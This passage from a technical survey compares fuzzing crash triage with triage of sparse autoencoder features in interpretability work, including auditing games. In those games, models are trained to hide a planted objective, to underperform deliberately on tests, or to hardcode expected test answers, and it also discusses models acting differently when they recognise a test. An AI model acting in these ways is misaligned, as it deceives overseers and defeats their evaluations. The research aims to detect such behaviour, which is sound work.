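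The severity of an error can depend on where it happens. According to Taylor (2019, *Episode 9*), ClusterFuzz rates a use-after-free in Chrome as high severity in most processes but as critical in the main browser process, because no sandbox limits the damage there.

Tools can also test how much control an attacker would have. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) describes a fuzzer that tampers with values passed between parts of a program. After a crash, it raises or lowers the tampered value slightly and reruns the program. If the address of the failed access changes with the value, an attacker could choose the address, which makes the bug much more dangerous. Of the ways to rank crashes, this is the closest to ablation, because the tool changes one thing and measures the effect.

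A newer approach leaves the judgement to a language model. In *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026), an agent shrinks each crashing test, looks for the root cause and records the type of bug, the attacker's control and the ways to trigger the bug. It then assigns the crash one of three levels: security bug, stability bug, or false alarm caused by misusing the program's interface.

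### AI-found vulnerability reports in 2026

Language models now also find vulnerabilities by reading code, and maintainers of open-source software have had to rank far more reports than before. The data-transfer tool curl received three or four security reports a week in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). During one bad stretch in October 2026, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. The security inbox of OpenSSL, an encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

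Most early AI reports to curl were worthless, but recent reports are often technically correct, so they take longer to handle. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that each takes hours to days to assess. Many describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities.

The largest public test of a model's severity ratings comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which used the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

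| Stage, by May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

In 91% of the checked cases, the model was right that there was a flaw, but people downgraded about three in ten of the real ones. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at published findings rated by both Claude and maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Ratings that put nine in ten findings in the top two classes are little help in deciding which to open first.

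By November, the total had reached 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's ledger listed 217 of these as fixed and about 1,650 as duplicates. The number of fixes is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic. But curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine.

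Maintainers have responded by ranking reports according to how much harm the bugs do in real use. Many AI reports to curl depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg intends to reject more of them when the bug doesn't hurt any actual users. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) gives his reasoning and his estimate that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity. Since 26 October, curl has handled low and medium reports in public, where anyone can help, and kept only high and critical ones private. Each public report is first tagged as unassessed, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) Stenberg invites outsiders to dispute the rating that replaces the tag.

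GitHub now requires each report about its own products to include a working demonstration of an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Other teams check their findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

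Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes four questions that the security firm Tuskira proposes for companies that use the software. The questions are whether the faulty code runs in production, who can reach it, whether anyone is attacking it, and whether existing defences would stop an attack. An auditor could ask the first question about a feature, because a feature that never activates in real use can usually wait. The other three assume that something harmful has already been identified, which is rarely true of a feature.

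### Activation strength and error rate

The cheapest way to rank features is by how strongly they activate. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for an image model that identifies aircraft. If $T_i$ is the set of 50 image patches that activate feature $i$ most strongly, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in T_i} f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

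Sharma looked through the top 100 of 8,192 features and recognised landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, among other things.

Activation strength has an arbitrary scale, because an SAE can shrink a feature's activations and lengthen its decoder vector to compensate. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector. But the resulting score measures only how much a feature contributes to the model's activations, and that contribution may have no effect on the rest of the model.

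Where researchers have data with correct answers, they can rank features by how often the model is wrong when each one is active. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), a tool called SAEfarer does this for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. A text counts if at least one of its tokens activates the feature, and the score is

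$$\text{error rate}_i = \frac{\text{misclassified texts that activate feature } i}{\text{all texts that activate feature } i}.$$

A user can also narrow the ranking to one kind of mistake, such as science articles that the model classifies as business. The score then resembles a crash report more closely than activation strength does, because the model has demonstrably made an error.

The error rate is unreliable for rare features. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of articles and a feature activates on only three. The chance that the model is wrong on all three is one in 1,000, so if all 6,144 features in SAEfarer's example dictionary were that rare, about six would have a 100% error rate by chance. SAEfarer shows both each feature's error rate and how often it activates, and a team should probably also set a minimum number of texts a feature must activate on.

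The score also doesn't show that the feature caused the mistakes. A feature for articles about technology companies may have a high error rate because such articles are hard to classify. When five PhD students tried SAEfarer for half an hour each, some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell from the short extracts whether the model or the dataset was wrong. The students generally found the rankings helpful, but they explored freely, so the trial doesn't show whether the rankings help people find problems faster than a random order would.

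### Ablation and attribution

To measure what a feature does, researchers can ablate it. Let $m$ be whatever they want to explain, such as the model's score for one answer. The effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ after they remove the feature's contribution from the activations:

$$\text{ablation}_i = m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Each active feature on each token needs its own run of the model, which could mean 150,000 runs for a 500-token reply. Attribution estimates all of these effects from one ordinary run and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive $m$ is to a small change in each activation:

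$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m.$$

The estimate is exact if $m$ changes in proportion to the activations but can be badly wrong otherwise. A sensible procedure is therefore to rank by attribution and confirm the top few hundred by ablation.

Both methods rank a feature too low if another feature can compensate for its absence. Ablating features in pairs would reveal this, but 300 active features on a single token form 44,850 pairs.

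A large effect must also be compared with a baseline, because removing almost anything may disturb the model a little. Sharma's design includes one control that removes a randomly chosen feature and another that passes the activations through the SAE without removing anything. The second is needed because the SAE's imperfect reconstruction could itself change the answer.

### Four rankings tested on robots

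The most direct comparison between rankings comes from robotics. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Testing a feature in these models takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the whole task to see whether the robot still succeeds.

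The researchers wanted features that respond to events such as grasping an object. To find these events without using the SAE, they reduced the path of the robot's gripper to the few points needed to redraw it closely with straight lines. They then grouped these points by camera image, robot position and progress through the task, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the attempts.

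A feature scores highly if its activation briefly spikes, steps up or steps down around an event. The researchers subtract the feature's average activation over the surrounding window, so a constantly high activation doesn't raise the score. They compared this ranking with two simpler ones, based on average activation near events and average activation over the whole task, and with live features picked at random.

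For each ranking, they set the top three or five features to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the share of tasks completed. The ranges cover four layers of the model.

| Ranking | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision and language part | π0.5, movement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | −19.2 points | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Average near events | −4.2 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
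| Average over the task | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Random live features | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

On OpenVLA, which normally completes 68% of the tasks, the event ranking clearly beat both random choice and the simpler rankings. In the movement part of π0.5, every ranking beat random choice by a wide margin, so ranking by activation strength was good enough. In π0.5's vision and language part, no single feature mattered much, and the rankings were barely distinguishable from random choice.

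On OpenVLA and in the movement part of π0.5, removing a feature chosen for one task hurt other tasks about as much. Many of the top features are therefore probably needed for movement in general, and these drops don't show that the features represent particular events. An ablation ranking tends to favour such general features. In a language model, the equivalent might be a feature for basic grammar.

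Success rates also don't reflect smaller changes. In another experiment, strengthening one ranked feature made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher while still completing the task. On a different task, a randomly chosen feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, an effect that anyone checking only the top-ranked features would have missed.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If a model's behaviour changes after further training, researchers can look for features whose activity changed with it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong advice about car repairs, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

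They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after such training and ranked the features by the increase in average activation,

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i^{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i^{\text{before}}].$$

They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. A feature was a strong candidate if adding it made the original model misbehave and subtracting it made the retrained model behave better. The strongest candidate was a "toxic persona" feature, which activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters.

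The dictionary had about two million features, so a random selection of 1,000 would have had roughly a one in 2,000 chance of including any particular one. Unless features with this effect are common, the ranking must have been much better than chance at finding them. But the steering tests covered only the features on the list, which would have left out any feature that the retrained model used differently but that had not become more active.

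The comparison between the original and retrained models also depends on the SAE's dictionary. If researchers train the SAE only on the original model, it will have no feature for a direction that first appears during retraining, and the change will show up only in the reconstruction error, if at all.

### Searching with chosen prompts

To find safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers mostly used prompts instead of ranking the whole dictionary. They wrote a prompt that involved a concept, such as a bug in code, and inspected the features most active on the relevant tokens. To remove features for grammar or general subject matter, they also compared sets of prompts and kept features that were active on one set but not the other.

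This can cut millions of features to a few dozen in minutes, and it works for features too rare to appear in a random sample of text. But the prompts determine which features it can find. Prompts about lying will turn up features for lying, but not necessarily the ones that are active when the model itself lies. To find those, an auditor would need prompts on which the model deceives users and similar prompts on which it doesn't.

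### Reading a circuit

A circuit is a set of features or other components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are one way to find circuits for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible next words. Each edge's weight measures how much one node directly contributes to another.

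A raw graph can have many thousands of nodes, so the tool prunes it. It ignores the signs of the weights and scales them so that the edges into each node add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table of weights, then $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the Dallas example, suppose a Texas feature supplies 70% of the input to the answer "Austin". A Dallas feature supplies 80% of the input to the Texas feature and 10% of the input to the answer directly. The Dallas feature's total influence on the answer is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66. The tool keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, and prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

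A person then groups nodes that seem to have the same function, such as several features for Texas, and tests the groups by suppressing them. Grouping the wrong nodes together can make a complicated mechanism look simple.

In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, including the failed ones, a team needs about 12 hours for each success and would get about eight successes in 100 hours.

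Automation has since made part of this cheap. Based on the cost Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured for their labelling agent in 2026, testing the labels for every feature in a 300-node graph would cost about \$2 and take a few minutes if the agents ran in parallel. A team could therefore build graphs for thousands of prompts, look for groups of features that recur, and suppress each group automatically. A mechanism that changes the answer on 40 of 50 prompts is worth a person's time before one that appears only once.

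Someone still has to judge whether the groups make sense and whether the tests support the explanation. Better labels won't fix every failed graph. The method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to at each step, so the graph doesn't explain why it attends to them, which is sometimes the main question. Other graphs fail because much of the influence comes from nodes that represent reconstruction error.

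### Behaviour that no feature explains

A ranking of features leaves out the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, because the error isn't broken down into features. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Even a small reconstruction error can contain information the model needs. In the robot study, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the tasks again. At a middle layer, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At the last layer, it explained 99.5%, and the robot still completed about 35% of the tasks. π0.5 worked about as well as before at every layer tested, including one where the SAE explained only 95.9%.

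The researchers attribute the failures to OpenVLA choosing each movement from a fixed set of steps, so that a small error can make it choose the wrong one and the mistakes build up. In failed runs, the robot usually stopped moving. The small number of live features in the middle and later layers may also have contributed. A reviewer looking only at the explained variance would have had no warning of these failures.

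Researchers should therefore rank the error alongside the features. The attribution formula works for it too, with $\mathbf{e}$ in place of $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, and the pieces add up:

$$(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m = \sum_i \text{attribution}_i + \mathbf{e} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m.$$

Suppose a sparse autoencoder's features contribute 1.2 to a model's score for deleting a file and the autoencoder's reconstruction error contributes 0.8. The error, which has no label, then accounts for 40% of the total. A team could compute this share for every prompt in a test set and add the prompts with the largest shares to the review list as separate findings.

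Because an error vector isn't readable, a person has to look at the prompts on which it has the largest effect. If those prompts share a property, the team can train a linear probe for that property or a further SAE on similar text. Examining the error is most important in ablation experiments. If removing every deception feature doesn't stop a model from deceiving, the behaviour may be passing through the error, and the features would wrongly look harmless.

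### Starting from a question or searching openly

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested SAEs on the concrete task of detecting harmful requests, including in kinds of prompts not used for training. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did this almost perfectly, while probes that used SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team argued for choosing a measurable task tied to a safety goal and trying the simplest method first.

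The best argument for this approach is that a task, like a fuzzer's oracle, gives researchers a way to tell that they have failed. Someone who browses a feature dictionary will nearly always find something interesting, but without a task they have no baseline to show whether a method that takes less work would have found it sooner. Starting with a question can also shorten the list of features enough for a person to read all of it, as it did in the rhyming study.

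The case for open search is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe needs examples of the behaviour it detects, so it can't be trained for a problem that no one has thought of. OpenAI's researchers knew that their retrained model misbehaved, but they had no reason to train a probe for quotations from villains. They found that feature because they had a dictionary to search. An auditor of a new model may not even know that the model misbehaves.

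SAEs have since done well on a concrete task too. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, several of them from Google DeepMind, built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On unfamiliar test data, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, their best version caught 89% of AI texts, while a language model trained directly on the task caught 53%.

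This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the rival detector was a retrained model, which can overfit its training data, rather than a linear probe on the original activations. Dugan and colleagues cite studies in which SAE features did no better than such probes. They argue that the main benefit is letting a person check the reasons for a decision. They also cite work that used SAEs to generate ideas, for example that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety tend to have low ratings. The method produced this idea without anyone suggesting it first, though someone could have guessed it.

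Much of the useful work in interpretability combines a specific question with an open-ended search, so the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" orientations that Barez and colleagues list separately overlap in practice. For example, researchers can compare two versions of a model to find what changed. That question is specific enough to produce a short list of findings and open enough to include surprises. For most teams that have two versions to compare, this is probably a better default than reading through a dictionary of features in order.

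### Features that are easy to explain

Ranking by ease of explanation favours what people already understand, as does a cutoff on label scores. Researchers can introduce this bias unintentionally. Sharma chose eight features for the ablation experiments because they were visually interpretable and varied. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but the results can't show how much the unexplained features mattered to the aircraft classifier.

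Dugan and colleagues tested how removing features with low-scoring labels affects their detector. They scored each feature's label by the correlation between a language model's predictions and the feature's relative activation on 50 texts, then built the detector once with all features and once with only those scoring above 0.7. The table gives the share of AI texts each version caught in the same unfamiliar data, again with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged.

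| Dictionary | All features | Well-explained features only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Gemma Scope SAEs | 82% | 61% |
| The same SAEs, trained further on texts from the task | 89% | 89% |

The filter removed features that clearly helped when applied to the existing SAEs, but it did not reduce performance once the SAEs had been trained further on relevant texts. This is possibly because the tuned features fit the subject better, so fewer useful patterns were spread over features without a clear meaning. The loss with the existing SAEs is more relevant to an auditor who downloads a public dictionary.

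The comparison probably understates the problem for safety. AI-written text has many overlapping signs, so a detector can lose some of them and still work. A rare form of deception might depend on a single feature, possibly a badly labelled one.

Researchers can reduce this bias by ranking features by effect before looking at their labels. They would rank each feature by its ablation effect or its change between two versions of the model, and only then check which of the top features have good explanations. Features without one would stay on the list. Auditing exercises with planted behaviour can test whether this approach finds more.

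### A worked priority calculation

Effect alone is a poor guide to how a team should spend its time. Some features with large effects are ordinary parts of the model's machinery, and reading about them changes nothing. A simple score takes this into account:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{size of effect} \times \text{chance that reading changes a decision}}{\text{hours needed}}.$$

The numbers in the following example are invented. A team is deciding whether to release a coding agent. The team measures the size of a feature's effect as the percentage of test runs whose outcome changes when they suppress that feature.

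| Feature | Effect | Chance of changing a decision | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting of commands | 20% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Signs that a task is a test | 8% | 25% | 2 | 1.0 |
| No good label; active before the agent deletes files | 15% | 30% | 6 | 0.75 |

The feature for signs of a test ranks first because, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the team may not be able to trust its other results. The formatting feature ranks last, although it has the largest effect and is the quickest to read, because everyone expects an agent to need correctly formatted commands.

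The chance of changing a decision is the least reliable number because it's a guess. The unlabelled feature would rank above the test feature if its chance were above 40% instead of 30%, and few people could justify choosing one estimate over the other. When two scores are this close, the team might spend half an hour on each feature before committing to either. An agent's first attempt at a label could also cut the six hours substantially.

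Teams should also write down these guesses and compare them with what happens. People later assessed the vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing had rated and found that the ratings were too high. If a team gives each of 40 features a 25% chance of changing a decision and only two do, it should lower its estimates for similar features. If a kind of feature it rated at 1% keeps changing decisions, it should move that kind up the list.

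## Checking whether the triage worked

Triage leaves most findings unread, so a team needs a way to estimate what it missed. Engineers can check a tool's groups against patches, as Klees and colleagues did for cxxfilt. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, repeats the advice to judge fuzzers by the known bugs they find rather than by stack hashes.

Sparse autoencoder features have no patches to check the triage against, so researchers can test their methods on artificial data or on models with a planted behaviour, or ask two people to interpret the same features.

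### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions. They trained SAEs with 3,200 entries, so a perfect SAE would have recovered every direction.

In the more realistic version, some directions could be up to 20,000 times more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the usual quality measure did not reveal the difference. A rare feature may therefore be missing from the dictionary before triage begins, in which case no ranking can recover it.

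*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test with 16,384 known features. Some features are active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" would be active only when "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries, because real SAEs probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

One of their measures is useful for deduplication. They match each SAE entry to the known feature with the most similar direction, then compute

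$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{number of different known features matched}}{\text{number of SAE entries}}.$$

If 4,096 entries match 3,500 different features, uniqueness is 0.85 and 596 entries are surplus. The matching also assigns every entry to a true group, so a team could run its own grouping tool on the entries and compute purity and inverse purity, as Herter and colleagues did for crashes.

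Both studies tested SAEs rather than triage, and both built their data assuming that every feature is a single direction. A grouping tool that fails under these conditions will probably fail on a real model too, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work on one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" in real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check whether popular SAE scores rise and fall with true quality, and a team could check its triage scores the same way.

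A real model can also provide an answer key if researchers already understand the task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used labelled prompts to compute reference directions for each name and for which name comes first. Their SAEs tended to split yes-or-no properties into many features with no clear meaning, which a good grouping tool should group back together. The SAEs also tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant properties, and no grouping tool can recover the weaker one if the SAE hasn't learned it.

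### Models with a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people or AI agents try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model got its flaw. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

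Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh on each run. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and gave their agents ten guesses per run. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a human team from the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI had to work out which of five models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

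| Test | Auditors | Result | Part played by SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Four human teams | Three teams found it | One of several tools |
| Same objective, 2025 | AI agents | 13% of single agents found it, 42% when agents pooled their findings | Helped if trained on the planted documents |
| Same objective, 2026 | AI agents | Some succeeded without the training data, using a tool that describes activations in words | No reliable benefit |
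| Deliberate underperformance, 2025 | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, later 2 of 5 | Tried only after the game |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agents | 35.5% of runs succeeded with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Little benefit, with one large exception |

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents in the hidden-objective game could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. The SAE may have served mainly as a way to search the training data. In the 2026 rerun, the SAE was trained only on general text, and the agents' reports cited features for single preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

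The exception in AuditBench was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Agents with chat alone identified this behaviour in one run out of 16, and agents with an SAE identified it in eight. Features about AI governance gave the agents with an SAE a subject to ask about. But agents with any of three other tools identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

These games test a whole investigation, so a loss doesn't show whether triage was at fault. But the organisers know which behaviour was planted and can look for it in the dictionary afterwards. If no feature represents it, the SAE has failed. If a suitable feature exists but is 400,000th on the list, or hidden in a group with a different label, triage has failed. A reviewer can also see the right feature and not realise what it means. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected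 test answers. Agents investigating it saw an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

To compare triage methods, researchers could therefore record the planted feature's position under each ranking and plot discovery curves against random order. This needs no auditors, so it would be easy to repeat on all 56 models. AuditBench's SAE tool also screens findings by discarding tokens whose active features have no common theme, and researchers could run the agents with and without that filter to see how much it hurts their results.

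A good test also needs decoys, because a method that flags everything will always find the planted flaw. Three of the five models in the UK game were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three and missed one of the two real cases. They then spent another 80 hours with permission to retrain the models, but still judged only two of the five correctly, up from one. Anthropic has since included two ordinary models alongside three planted saboteurs in a blind test of its own audit process.

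### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

The results also depend on how the developers planted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Even so, interpretability tools found the quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's transcripts. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they found that SAEs gave little valid signal.

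*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should also stay about as capable as the original. It tracks five properties, of which the study behind the 2025 game had reported only one, how often the model showed the planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also considers it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps with natural ones.

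Fuzzing researchers had a similar problem with artificial bugs. Schloegel and colleagues report that such bugs are often shallow and easy for fuzzers to reach, and that researchers generally no longer recommend them for evaluations. Some newer benchmarks put real bugs back into a program by reversing their fixes.

AI developers could do something similar with old versions of their models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to faulty training data. A company that kept such versions could test its triage on flaws that nobody planted.

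### Two people reading the same features

Double review tests whether a team's judgements are repeatable. Two people read the same features without seeing each other's notes, then compare which ones they flagged for further work.

Suppose they read 400 features. One person flags 20, the other flags 25, and ten features are on both lists. They gave the same verdict on 375 features, or 94%. But most features are uninteresting, so two people flagging at random at those rates would agree on about 89%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

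$$\kappa = \frac{0.938 - 0.894}{1 - 0.894} \approx 0.41,$$

where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A team with a kappa of 0.41 should discuss its disagreements and write clearer criteria before it reads much more.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many interesting features both reviewers missed. The second reviewer flagged half of the first reviewer's 20 features. If the second reviewer catches half of all interesting features, then their 25 flags are about half of the total, and the sample contains about 50. Together the reviewers flagged 35, so they both missed about 15. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many they catch again.

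The estimate assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. But they read the same texts and tend to miss the same difficult features, so 15 is probably too low. Mistaken flags push the estimate up, because they rarely overlap. Agreement also doesn't show that a judgement is correct, since both reviewers can draw the same wrong conclusion from a misleading set of examples.

No published study appears to have measured how well reviewers agree on which features deserve further work. The nearest evidence is from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of whom hand-graded 186 machine-written descriptions of activations and found 97% agreement with an automatic grader. That is encouraging for automatic grading, but it doesn't show how often two people would flag the same feature.

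### What a sample of rejected features can rule out

A team can check its screening by reading a random sample of what it rejected. Suppose it reads 300 features from a rejected pile of ten million and finds nothing of interest. If a share $p$ of the pile were interesting, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same bound.

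One percent of ten million is 100,000, so the pile could still contain up to that many interesting features.

| Rejected features read, none interesting | 95% upper bound | Most that could remain in ten million | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 |

A small sample can catch a screen that discards interesting features in bulk, which is well worth five hours of work. However, no sample of practical size can show that the pile contains no dangerous feature. If one of the 300 is interesting, the bound rises to about 1.6%, but the team also learns which screen rejected it.

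The team should sample each screen's rejects separately. If one screen accounts for only 2% of all rejects, a sample of 300 drawn from all of them will contain about six features from that screen, too few to judge it.

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise interesting features. The team can test this by mixing known examples into the sample without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers spot eight out of ten, the team should divide the 1% bound by 0.8, which gives 1.25%. The correction is rough with only ten examples, but it is better than assuming that reviewers never miss anything.

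### The chance that the next feature opens a new group

To find out how much of a dictionary remains unexplored, a team can draw features at random and sort them into groups. Suppose 200 features fall into 60 groups, and 25 of those groups contain only one of the drawn features. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next random feature belongs to a new group is

$$\frac{\text{groups seen exactly once}}{\text{features drawn}} = \frac{25}{200} = 12.5\%.$$

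This works because any of the 200 features could have been drawn last. Of these, 25 would have started a new group in that position, because each is the only drawn feature in its group.

The estimate also means that about 12.5% of all features, or nearly 1.5 million in a dictionary with 11.7 million live features, belong to groups that don't appear in the sample. With only 200 draws, the uncertainty is large. If ten groups appeared exactly twice, the 95% range would be roughly 6% to 19%.

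The estimate depends on how finely the team groups its features. If the threshold is so strict that every feature is its own group, the estimate is always 100%. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold.

Good-Turing doesn't work on a ranked list, because it assumes random draws. In the earlier number-line example, FPF picked 0, 30 and 11 first, one from each of the three groups. Each group had then appeared exactly once, so the formula would give a 100% chance that the next pick came from a new group, although none was left. Other rankings can make the estimate too low. If the 200 most active features are all about grammar and fall into a few large groups, the estimate will be close to zero while most of the dictionary is still unexplored.

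A team that reads mostly from a ranked list therefore needs a separate random sample of all live features, including the rejected ones. It should mix the two lists so that reviewers can't tell which one a feature came from.

### Species estimates in fuzzing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use them to judge how many species a survey has missed. Each test input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the program counts as its species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the same approach can predict other discoveries, including the number of bugs a fuzzer will expose.

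Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. If a sanitizer would catch any vulnerability and has caught none so far, the chance of a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability.

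The alternative was to look at how long ago AFL last found a new path, which is a poor guide. After 12 hours, the last discovery was 18 minutes old, but after 24 hours it was only 31 seconds old, even though discoveries had become much rarer.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. Böhme used the Chao1 formula,

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S$ is the number of paths found in $n$ inputs, $f_1$ the number seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. The counts at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The first estimate was therefore probably too high, and the second was certainly too low.

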